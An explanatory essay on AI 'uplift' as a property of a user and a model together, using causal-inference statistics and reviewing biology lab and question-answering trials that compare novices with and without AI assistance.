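# AI uplift as a property of a user and a model together

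## What uplift measures and what it means to call it relational

Uplift is how much access to an AI model changes a person's performance on a task, compared with what the same person could do with a stated alternative, usually internet search. The term comes up mostly in AI safety, where the concern is that a model could make someone more able to do harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define "harmful capability uplift" as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm with a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) beyond what conventional tools allow. So a model that repeats what a search engine would have found in a minute adds very little uplift, however alarming its answer looks. Companies already act on estimates of uplift. According to the *International AI Safety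 Report 2026* (2026), developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Uplift can also be negative, since some people do worse with a model than without one.

To get a benchmark score, a developer runs the model on a fixed set of questions and counts the correct answers, without involving any users. In a human uplift study, researchers usually assign people at random either to work with the model or to join a control group without it, then compare the two groups. *ChatBench* (2025) used questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for AI models, to measure how well the model answered alone, how well people answered alone, and how well people answered after a conversation with the model. Uplift is the people's score with the model minus their score without it. The model's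 own score is not part of this calculation, but Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measuring it because it helps show whether the people contributed something or just passed on the model's output.

Uplift may be relational, meaning that it belongs to a model and a group of users together, though people talk about "the uplift of a model" as if it were a fact about the model, like its size or price. Distance is relational in this sense, because Lisbon can only be distant from some other place. Whether uplift is relational, and how much that matters, depends on the exact claim, and distinguishing the possible claims takes a little statistics.

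### Potential outcomes

The standard vocabulary for causal effects comes from the statistician Donald Rubin, and Holland (1986) set it out for a wide audience in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. A unit *u* (a person, a plot of land, a household) has two potential values of a later response *Y*, one under a treatment *t* and one under a control *c*. The causal effect is the difference between them. Holland's full phrase for it is the effect of *t*, relative to *c*, on *u*, as measured by *Y*. He thought people kept forgetting the control in particular, and insisted that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause".

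For uplift, the unit is a person, the treatment is access to a model, the control might be a search engine, and the response is success or failure at a task. Since the same person might succeed on one attempt and fail on another, it is convenient to work with probabilities. Write *p*₁(*u*) for the chance that person *u* succeeds with the model and *p*₀(*u*) for the chance that the same person succeeds without it. Then

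uplift for *u* = *p*₁(*u*) − *p*₀(*u*).

If a student has a 10 per cent chance of finishing an assignment using the textbook and a 30 per cent chance using a chatbot, the uplift is 20 percentage points.

Nobody can observe that difference directly. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference, and gave the example of a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. We can see the child's test score after only one of them. Sometimes a scientist can assume that units do not differ in the relevant way, as when a piece of laboratory equipment behaves today as it did yesterday. Otherwise, Holland explained, the scientist can estimate an average effect over a population instead of an individual effect, using some people to learn about the treatment and others to learn about the control. Uplift studies take this second approach because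 people differ in relevant ways. Their results therefore describe whichever population the researchers averaged over.

Two kinds of average matter. The average treatment effect is the mean difference across everyone in the population:

ATE = E[*p*₁(*u*) − *p*₀(*u*)],

where E means "the average over the people in the population". The conditional average treatment effect is the same mean among people who share a characteristic *x*, such as having a biology degree:

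CATE(*x*) = E[*p*₁(*u*) − *p*₀(*u*) | *X* = *x*],

where the bar reads "given that". Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, treat both as versions of one formula that differ only in what the analyst conditions on. They also point out a limit. Even if *x* includes everything the researchers measured about a person, two people with the same *x* may gain different amounts, so a conditional average is still an average. If *x* sorts the population into groups, the overall effect is just the groups' effects, each weighted by that group's share of the population. Those weights are easy to overlook, and they can decide which of two models comes out on top.

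### Two models and two kinds of user

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose novices succeed at a task 5 per cent of the time without AI and experts 60 per cent, and two models change these rates as follows:

| | Without AI | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 25% (+20 points) | 10% (+5 points) |
| Experts | 60% | 65% (+5 points) | 85% (+25 points) |

This might happen if A explains the basics patiently, while B gives terse, technically deep answers that are useful only to people who can already follow them.

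In a population that is 90 per cent novices, A's average uplift is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 18.5 points and B's is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 7 points. In a population that is 90 per cent experts, A's average falls to 6.5 points and B's rises to 23. The ranking reverses although neither model has changed. The two averages are equal when novices make up four sevenths of the population, about 57 per cent. Even with correct arithmetic, a laboratory that recruited students would conclude that A needs the stricter safeguards, while one that recruited professionals would conclude that B does.

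The comparison also depends on the scale. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, success with the model divided by success without it. A multiplies a novice's chances by 5 and an expert's by about 1.08, while B multiplies them by 2 and about 1.42. A still helps novices more, and B still helps experts more. But on this scale A's help to novices is far larger than B's help to experts, although B's experts gain more points. With 90 per cent experts, the average of everyone's individual ratio is 1.475 for both models, whereas the average gain in points was 23 for B and 6.5 for A. If someone had no chance without AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has made a new capability possible.

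This matters when users differ as much as a lone amateur and a government do. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of biological risks, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) suggest that states and groups with similar resources may get less relative uplift because they start from a high level. Even a modest improvement could still matter more in absolute terms, because these groups have specialists and advanced laboratories to exploit it. They want evaluators to report uplift separately for each relevant user group.

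### Three claims of rising strength

"Uplift is relational" can mean at least three things, and it helps to give them names.

The size claim is that a model gives some groups of users more uplift than others. This is the weakest of the three claims, and hardly anyone disputes it. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly gave AI access to some of 673 final-year IT apprentices at German vocational schools. On tasks beyond the apprentices' training, AI raised productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points, and the effects were generally larger for apprentices who scored above the median on AI literacy. Such variation is familiar from medical research. Bi and colleagues note that effects estimated in one population rarely carry over unchanged to another.

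Under the stronger ranking claim, which of two models gives more uplift can depend on who is using them. In 1985 Gail and Simon distinguished quantitative interactions, where a treatment helps some groups more than others, from qualitative ones, where it helps some groups and harms others. With model A as the treatment and model B as the control, the table shows a qualitative interaction, because A gives novices 15 points more uplift than B and gives experts 20 points less. If only the size claim were true, a regulator could find out which of two models gives more uplift by testing them on whatever group was easiest to recruit. Even then, the regulator could not use that group to check a fixed limit, such as "no more than 10 points", because one group might be over the limit and another under it.

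Direct evidence for the ranking claim is harder to find, because a study has to compare at least two models across at least two kinds of user. Most studies compare one model with a control group. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR designed the pilot to measure uplift for researchers, so the results rank the two models for researchers but not for beginners.

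There is better evidence for a related point, that models rank differently when they are evaluated with users than without them. *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (2025) compared 20 benchmarks for audio models with the preferences of people who had used the models, and none of the benchmarks ranked the models in exactly the same order as the users did. That counts against inferring uplift from a benchmark, but the study measured users' preferences rather than their performance, and it does not show that two groups of users would rank the models differently.

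*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) describes a reversal that requires no difference in users' skill. In its worked example, two models draft emails. Both write a usable routine email nine times in ten, but the better model writes an excellent one much more often, and users who get an excellent draft come back with a harder request. On hard requests, the better model succeeds 70 per cent of the time and its rival 30 per cent. The better model is at least as good on every type of request, yet its success rate over two rounds is about 81 per cent against the rival's 87, because more of its users move on to harder work. One could reasonably reply that those users are better off and that uplift on a fixed task has not reversed. But comparing success rates in live use, where people choose their own tasks, could still mislead.

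Bi and colleagues repeat an old warning from medical trials that subgroup analyses tend to be too small and that the reversals they turn up often fail to replicate. In an example from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a study large enough to find a moderate overall effect might have only a 10 per cent chance of detecting a plausible difference between novices and experts. Failing to find a difference is therefore only weak evidence that none exists, and the same caution applies to a striking reversal in a small trial.

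The completeness claim, the strongest of the three, is that no statement of uplift is complete until it names a population of users. Unlike the other two, it is a claim about meaning, and it follows more or less directly from Holland's definition, since an average has to be taken over some population. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience running uplift studies. Their paper, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, describes such a study as estimating the effect "of a specific model for a specific population on a specific task" at one point in time. The *Principles and Guidelines* paper has a template for reporting results, with blanks for the population, task, type of AI access, outcome, comparison and study period. Its contributors suspect that any claim that doesn't fit the template overreaches.

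A sceptic could object that this is trivial. Every drug effect is an effect on some population of patients, yet people say that aspirin relieves headaches without confusing anybody. That seems right, and in practice the completeness claim rests on how much people's responses differ. Leaving out the population is harmless when the people we care about all respond in roughly the same way. It becomes a mistake to the extent that the size of the uplift varies between them, and a worse one if the ranking varies too.

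### The fixed-ceiling view

One can accept this arithmetic and still think that users are a side issue. On the fixed-ceiling view, a model's maximum performance is set when its developers finish building it, and users differ only in how close they get to it. Getting closer, through better prompts, better tools or persistence, is called elicitation. On this view, a trial with many unskilled users mostly measures their lack of skill.

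The best argument for this view is that users may get better at using a model over time. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people confuse how well users can do a task with AI today with how well they would do it if a company released the model and everyone spent a few years getting better at using it. Someone deciding whether a release is safe often needs to know the second. Another interviewee expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might well succeed after six months of learning. If users keep improving, it is prudent to measure the most the model could help them. This can also be faster than testing users. Human trials take months and new models arrive constantly, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression that would predict uplift from a model's benchmark scores, with human trials kept for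 spot checks and for cases where the predicted uplift exceeds a danger threshold.

The simplest form of the view is testable. Suppose a person's success with a model is *r*(*u*) × *c*, where *c* is the model's ceiling and *r*(*u*) is the share of it that this person reaches with any model. Uplift would still vary in size because people start from different places. If the ceiling is 90 per cent and everyone reaches it, someone who began at 5 per cent gains 85 points and someone who began at 60 gains 30. But the model with the higher ceiling would be at least as good for every user, so the models' ranking could never reverse from one user to another. The simple version is therefore compatible with the size claim but not the ranking claim.

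A defender of the ceiling can reconcile it with a genuine reversal by letting the share depend on the model as well as the person, on the grounds that some models are harder to use. But the ceiling then loses most of its usefulness, because nobody could work out a novice's uplift from it without knowing how well novices use that particular model.

It is also unclear what the ceiling measures. If it is the best the model can do alone, a skilled person working with the model might exceed it, and Vaccaro and colleagues define a separate ratio to detect such cases. If it is the best any person could do with the model, it already describes a model paired with a very good user. The regression proposal also depends on users. Its inputs are facts about models, but its coefficients would come from earlier trials on people, so a formula fitted to students would predict uplift for students.

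Still, the view may sometimes be a good approximation. Li proves that a comparison on fixed prompts and a comparison in live use must agree when one model's advantage on the fixed prompts is large enough relative to the shift in what users ask and the unevenness of the new model's performance. Something similar probably holds for kinds of user. If one model is far better than another at everything, only a very unusual population of users would reverse their order. The order could reverse more easily if the models were closely matched and had different strengths.

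### What goes into the relation

The most obvious feature of a user is prior skill in the field, which could raise or lower uplift. Beginners have more to gain, but Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Chan and colleagues also think experts are more likely to gain speed and breadth than new skills.

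Skill with AI is separate from skill in the subject. Anand (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had people teach themselves a technical subject with either traditional resources or a language model. The average gain was significant but varied widely between people, and neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who improved. The ability to draw out, filter and check the model's output did predict it. Giving participants conceptual maps narrowed the spread of results, so some of what looks like a trait of the user may depend on how the work is organised.

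Uplift also depends on the interface, which is everything between the person and the model, such as a plain chat window, a set of tools, or software that lets the model carry out many steps on its own. The interface can change without notice. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that nominally the same model had begun refusing more requests while the practitioner's team was still designing its study.

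Time is how many hours the user has, and persistence is whether they keep going after a useless answer or a refusal. Two people with the same eight hours can differ enormously in persistence. Resources are whatever else the user can draw on, such as money, colleagues and equipment. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, whereas an organised group can pool skills and infrastructure to act on the same information.

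Uplift depends on the task as well as the user. Brosch and colleagues found that gains tended to be larger on tasks where apprentices did worst without AI. Researchers studying misuse usually have to pick one of many routes to a harmful goal, and finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on the others.

Finally, uplift depends on what the control group uses. A practitioner in the interviews pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so even "without AI" means "with some earlier tool". METR's figure of 1.8 is the uplift from Fable 5 relative to Opus 4.6. There is no reason to expect the same figure from a trial comparing Fable 5 with a search engine, even with the same researchers and task.

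## A laboratory trial with 153 novices

From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, teaching themselves techniques that biologists use to build viruses. Half of them had AI models to help, and half had only the internet. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial because models were already outscoring experts on written biology tests, and nobody knew whether a beginner could turn that knowledge into working experiments. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported that AI made no clear difference to how many people completed the main sequence of tasks. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

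### Who took part and what they could use

A novice was someone with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most participants (81 per cent) were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI, taught with generic examples, before the researchers randomly assigned them to groups. They could then attend 39 four-hour lab sessions, but were not allowed to continue the work or study at home.

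The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific papers. They could read forums but not post on them, and the organisers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The 77 people in the AI group had the same internet access plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters companies use to catch dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much the models could help rather than how well the filters worked.

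The trial had five tasks. The warm-up was handling small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA into a specified design (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The last task was measuring a quantity of RNA. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, so participants had to find a procedure themselves and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

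### The main result and the forecasts

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, since failing any one of them would stop a person from building a virus from start to finish. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The P value was 0.759. In other words, if AI made no difference at all, the AI group would still do at least this well about three times in four. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain summary of the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

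| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

Experts had expected AI to help more than it did. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were that 12 per cent of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent would with it, a difference of 15 percentage points, or 2.25 times as many.

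The trial refutes that forecast as a difference in percentage points, but not as a ratio. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, so the forecast gain falls outside it. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecast ratio of 2.25. The forecasters were clearly too optimistic about how many novices would finish with AI, but so few people finished in either group that the trial can't show whether AI doubles a small chance of success.

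AI most plausibly helped with cell culture. The difference of 14 points just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, with 80 per cent of those with AI succeeding compared with 62.5 per cent of those without (P = 0.025). The researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests. If the five tasks were independent and AI helped with none of them, at least one would produce a P value of 0.059 or lower about a quarter of the time. However, people with AI also succeeded sooner and typically needed three attempts instead of four, which makes luck a less convincing explanation.

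### Partial progress and the pooled estimate

Success or failure is a crude measure when most people fail, so Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. At every step except the last one in cloning, the share of people who got that far was larger in the AI group. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a few capable people can put their group ahead at many steps. A statistical model that took the order of the steps into account gave a probability of 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

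After seeing the results, the researchers also analysed all five tasks together in one statistical model, which used the evidence on each task to inform the estimates for the others and allowed for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI probably helped the average novice a little, but it may have slightly reduced their chances of success, and it is unlikely to have tripled them. An unusually good user could have gained more.

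### Did some novices gain more than others?

Hong and colleagues tested whether the effect of AI varied with novices' prior biology experience, their self-reported AI experience, and their scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning. The effect did not vary significantly with any of the three. They could run these tests only on cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks.

The trial's estimates of how uplift varies with experience are too uncertain to rule out much. Across all participants, AI multiplied the odds of success at cell culture (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 1.8. For a novice with more biology experience than average, scoring about 9 on the trial's 30-point survey, where the average was just under 5, a rough calculation gives a best estimate of only 1.2. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.6, which would be negative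 uplift, to about 2.4. The estimate for experience with AI also suggested that people with less of it gained more, and was about as uncertain.

The group was also too uniform for a strong test. Participants averaged about half a point out of six on the survey's cell culture section, so the "more experienced" ones mostly had only slightly more experience than the rest. Everyone had taken the same AI course, which may have narrowed the differences in AI skill. Another limitation is that participants took the reasoning test at the end, and only 127 of them did so. They averaged about 115, on a scale where the general population averages 100. Those with higher scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture, and their advantage was about the same with AI as without it.

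The tests are evidence against a steep rise in uplift with a little extra biology. One might have expected such a rise from Chan and colleagues' suggestion that some university biology helps people ask better questions. The tests don't show whether a doctoral student or a working virologist would have gained more, because none took part. They also don't show that skill in using AI is unimportant, since years of casual chatbot use may not make anyone good at checking a laboratory procedure.

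Model use in the AI group ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Heavier users didn't do significantly better at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence that more AI use doesn't simply bring more success. This evidence is weak because participants chose how much to use the models. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit.

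### What a shorter or longer trial would have found

The trial lasted eight weeks for practical reasons, and its findings depend on that length. The clearest example is the warm-up task, liquid handling. Half the AI group had mastered it after about two days, and half the internet group after about three. Stopping the trial after two days would have shown that AI gave people an advantage at a basic skill. By the end, 82 per cent of the AI group and 78 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, so AI's main benefit on this task was an earlier start on the next one.

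For cell culture, the internet group did not catch up. Half the AI group had succeeded by day 31, and half the internet group by day 45. On average, the AI group was only about six days faster, if everyone who never succeeded counts as having taken the trial's full 53 days. That equals an average lead of about 11 percentage points over the whole trial, including the opening days when nobody could have finished. The final lead was 14 points, so the gap must have opened well before the end, and a trial a week or two shorter would probably have led to much the same conclusion about this task.

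In a longer trial, the internet group might eventually have caught up at cell culture too, which would mean that AI had made people faster but hadn't enabled them to do anything new. The speed would still matter to someone with a deadline. But the AI group was further along in most of the unfinished work, and with extra months it might have completed more tasks. Participants could not start on virus production until they had grown cells successfully, so those who grew cells sooner had more time for virus production. The RNA task opened only at session 23, which left about three weeks for it.

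The users and the models would have changed as well. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote in an essay for METR that trials like this one measure a model's maximum capability combined with participants' ability to use it, and that many people may be slow to learn to use models. In the AI group, 40 per cent never uploaded a photograph, though it is unclear whether photographs would have helped. He also noted that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial ran. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week, so the trial barely tested either.

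### Wrong advice at a step done on a computer

The most obvious reading of the main result was that AI can explain laboratory work but can't do it for you. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, checked this against participants' conversations and notebooks. It looked at the planning stage of molecular cloning, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and the right method for joining them. This stage is done entirely on a computer, and it is where the researchers expected a model to be most useful.

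Judging by the notebooks, 29 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had a plan that could have worked. Of the rest, 27 used a wrong combination of DNA pieces in their last attempt and four used the wrong method. This stage had looked easier in the original analysis, which counted 56 people as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 people completed the task, so most of the others seemed to have had a good plan and failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones.

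So 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent, succeeded at the bench, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21 per cent. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41 per cent as an upper limit, because nobody knows how the other 31 people would have done with a correct plan. If they had all failed anyway, the rate would be 12 out of 60, or 20 per cent. They might well have done worse than the 29, since people who plan carefully may also work more carefully at the bench. The recount also uses each person's last attempt. Anyone who started with a good plan, carried it out badly and then switched to a bad plan would count as a planning failure, even though poor handling came first.

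In the transcripts, the models often gave wrong advice at this stage. That would explain why people with AI did no better than the control group only if the control group planned about equally well, which seems to be roughly what happened. Hong and colleagues found that people with AI made their first request for cloning materials sooner but requested correct materials at about the same rate as people without it. The models saved time, but their plans were no more reliable than what a novice could put together using a search engine.

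Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poor prompts much better than the mid-2025 models did. This makes the 2025 result a less reliable guide to newer models, and it weakens the simplest form of the fixed-ceiling view. If a clumsy prompt now gets a good answer, how close someone gets to the ceiling depends on the model as well as the person. Novices should gain the most, because they presumably write more of the poor prompts.

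### Ten people at Los Alamos

A much smaller study helps explain why some wrong advice does more damage than other wrong advice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory attempted a three-day task with harmless bacteria. None had worked in a biology lab before. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. On the first attempt, one person without AI and three with it completed the task. After a second attempt, the totals rose to three without AI and four with it. Laboratory tests confirmed the intended product for two of the three and three of the four.

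With five people in each group, these differences could easily be chance. Experts also gave hints when someone got stuck, which removed one of the main obstacles a beginner working alone would face. The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed. Users complained that o1's answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work. Earlier volunteers had tried a version that used a camera and voice. The researchers expected beginners to like it, but people found it distracting and mostly went back to the written instructions. It also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

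The invented button confused people, but anyone at the machine could see that something was wrong. A novice who gets the wrong pieces of DNA has no such warning. Participants in the Active Site trial could send off their finished DNA and learn within a day that it didn't match the design, but only after doing the bench work, and a beginner could easily blame clumsy handling instead of the plan. An expert might have spotted the error on the screen. Hong and colleagues similarly suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or to know what to ask next. That is a reasonable guess, but the trial had no experts to compare them with.

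### Missing skill or bad advice?

AI may have had a weak effect because novices lacked hands-on skill that a model can't supply, or because they followed advice they couldn't recognise as bad. The pattern across tasks favours the second explanation. Cell culture depends heavily on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and people usually learn it from a mentor. If hands-on skill were the main barrier, AI should have helped least with cell culture and most with the computer work in cloning. But it helped most with cell culture, where participants got usable step-by-step instructions, and not at all with cloning. More than half of the internet group also succeeded at cell culture, without a mentor or AI.

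But bad advice on cloning can't be the whole explanation. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed. Only 18 per cent of the AI group succeeded at virus production, which didn't depend on their own cloning because the organisers supplied the DNA. If everyone in the AI group had succeeded at cloning and nothing else had changed, no more than 18 per cent could have completed all three core tasks. That would have been well above the actual 5.2 per cent but below the forecast of 27 per cent. Some of these failures may also have come from bad advice during the lab work rather than the planning, so they aren't a clean measure of hands-on skill.

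Behind this is an older dispute about whether misuse is limited by tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. Many people have found that idea reassuring, because a would-be attacker can't download years of laboratory experience. In October 2026 Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimated that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, that following a whole procedure in order and recognising common failures take weeks to months, and that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and they point to the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the thousands of students,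 some still at school, who enter an annual contest to engineer organisms.

Most of those students had teachers and equipment, so their numbers are better evidence that basic skills can be taught than that people can learn them alone. The trial is better evidence about learning alone. It supports Jia and colleagues on cell culture, where most people succeeded on their own within weeks, though in a fully equipped lab. It supports them less on the longer sequence, which only 9 of 153 people completed. Their timescale also suggests that eight weeks was long enough to test whether people could learn basic techniques, but not whether they could become good at unfamiliar problems. Nelly Mak co-wrote both this essay and the reanalysis, so the two are not independent.

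A future trial could test whether poor advice or missing skill holds novices back by giving some of them a plan that an expert had already checked. If most still failed in the lab, missing skill would be the main barrier, and if most succeeded, better advice would be enough.

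## Novices who beat experts but not the model alone

AI made no clear difference to how many novices finished the laboratory tasks, but it made a large difference to how well novices solved biology problems on a computer. In February 2026, Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, published a study of such problems with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley. Novices did far better with AI than with the internet alone, and with AI they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the models often scored even higher on their own.

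### Who took part and what they gained

The 57 participants were supposed to be new to biology, but not necessarily to AI. The 47 who took the long coding tasks had a background in science or technology and could program in Python. The other ten answered written questions. Most of them had studied subjects like English, film or psychology, though one was working towards a computer science degree. Some people in both groups had experience testing language models or writing prompts, and at least one participant mentioned past laboratory work.

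The tasks came from eight benchmarks. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for many of the written questions to 13 hours for a long virology exercise. People with AI could use several leading 2025 models side by side, and they sent about a third of their messages to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every half hour, all participants had to submit their best guess and their confidence in it.

The researchers' main result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, so it makes the gain in accuracy sound a bit larger than it is. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, roughly three and a half times as high, which means novices with AI still missed more than four questions in five.

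The AI group scored higher on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was the 13-hour virology exercise, where it averaged 53 per cent and the internet group averaged 58. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they think this changed the task from searching for information to reading it. If they are right, the uplift disappeared because the control group had a better alternative to AI than usual, and the same models might have helped a great deal without the paper.

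On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, novices with AI scored 27.7 per cent and experts scored 22.2. On questions about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3 and 31.0. Experts did better on molecular biology methods, scoring 32.5 per cent to the novices' 25.3. The novices' higher scores are less impressive than they look, because the experts had less time and no AI. The comparisons also don't show how far ahead an expert with the same model would be.

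The samples were also small. Each coding task had 15 participants, but most written questions had only two, drawn from the same ten people. The researchers used two schemes for assigning people to conditions, so the 4.16 figure combines two designs as well as two kinds of participant.

About 90 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence than asking them directly would have given, because the researchers had an AI model label participants' notes about their work, and the suggested topics for those notes didn't include safeguards. Anyone who met a refusal but didn't mention it would count as having had no difficulty. Some of the benchmarks also cover general laboratory knowledge, which safeguards would rarely need to block.

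### Two standards to beat

The more surprising result came from running the models on the same questions without a human:

| Test | Novices with AI | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology methods | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

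Users scored higher than the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, but the test had only 18 questions, with one participant on each. The users' score of 27.8 per cent is five right answers, and the best model's score is equivalent to just under four. Comparing users with the best model is also a little unfair to them, because some of that model's lead may be luck and nobody could have known in advance which model to trust.

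Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning for this comparison from the start. They want every study to score at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools (H), the model alone (A), and people using the model through the interface they would have in real life (HA). Their uplift ratio is HA / H, and they add a stricter one:

synergy ratio = HA / max(H, A),

where max(H, A) is whichever of the two scores is higher. A synergy ratio above 1 means that the pair does better than either could alone, which is much harder to achieve. On the human pathogen questions, novices without AI scored 10.4 per cent, so the uplift ratio was almost 4 while the synergy ratio was almost exactly 1. On molecular biology methods AI helped too, but the synergy ratio was only about a half.

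A little algebra connects the two. When the model is better than the unaided person,

HA / H = (A / H) × (HA / A).

The first factor is the model's lead over the person. The second is the share of the model's own score that the person keeps, which is *r*(*u*) in the fixed-ceiling view. The biology results suggest that this share varies with the task, since the same small group kept about half of the model's score on one test and 70 per cent on another.

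### How a user can make a good model worse

Participants could have pasted in each question and copied the answer, and four in five did ask for a direct answer at some point. Since they scored lower than the model alone, they must have lost right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, whether by prompting poorly, choosing the wrong model or overruling a good answer.

Suppose a model gets a share *a* of questions right. Its user spoils a share *s* of those right answers and fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones. Together they score

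*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Suppose a user spoils one in five of a model's right answers and fixes one in ten of its wrong ones. With a model that gets 50 questions out of 100 right, this user loses ten and gains five, for a total of 45. With a model that gets 80 right, the same user loses 16 and gains two, for a total of 66. The user scores higher with the better model but falls 14 points short of that model alone, compared with five points for the weaker one. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time leaves few errors to catch, so a user must fix wrong answers at more than four times the rate of spoiling right ones to improve on its score.

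The formula also predicts that users will narrow the gap between two models, from 30 points to 21 in the example. *ChatBench* found a much larger reduction with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The models were 25 points apart when working alone, 9 points apart when people took questions straight to the AI, and 5 points apart when people had to attempt each question themselves first. Users phrased questions more ambiguously than the benchmark did, but they sometimes caught mistakes, and the weaker model made more mistakes.

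*ChatBench* is good evidence that uplift can't be determined from a model's own score, but it doesn't support the ranking claim, because the stronger model stayed ahead. Under the formula, the stronger model always stays ahead if users spoil correct answers and fix wrong ones at the same rates with both models, and the two rates add up to less than one. For the order to reverse, the stronger model would have to be unusually easy to misread, or the weaker model's errors unusually easy to spot.

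### What users did with their time

In the biology study, scores in the AI group rose over time on most benchmarks, while scores in the internet group barely changed. If everyone had stopped after the first half hour, the measured uplift would probably have been smaller, even with the same people and models.

Novices in the study who deferred more to the models also tended to do better, which makes sense when the model is usually the better judge but not when it is often wrong. Yet 83 per cent of participants with AI tried to verify what it told them, and about half expressed doubt when comparing answers from different models. One participant got opposite advice from Claude and Gemini on a single detail and had to do outside research to settle it.

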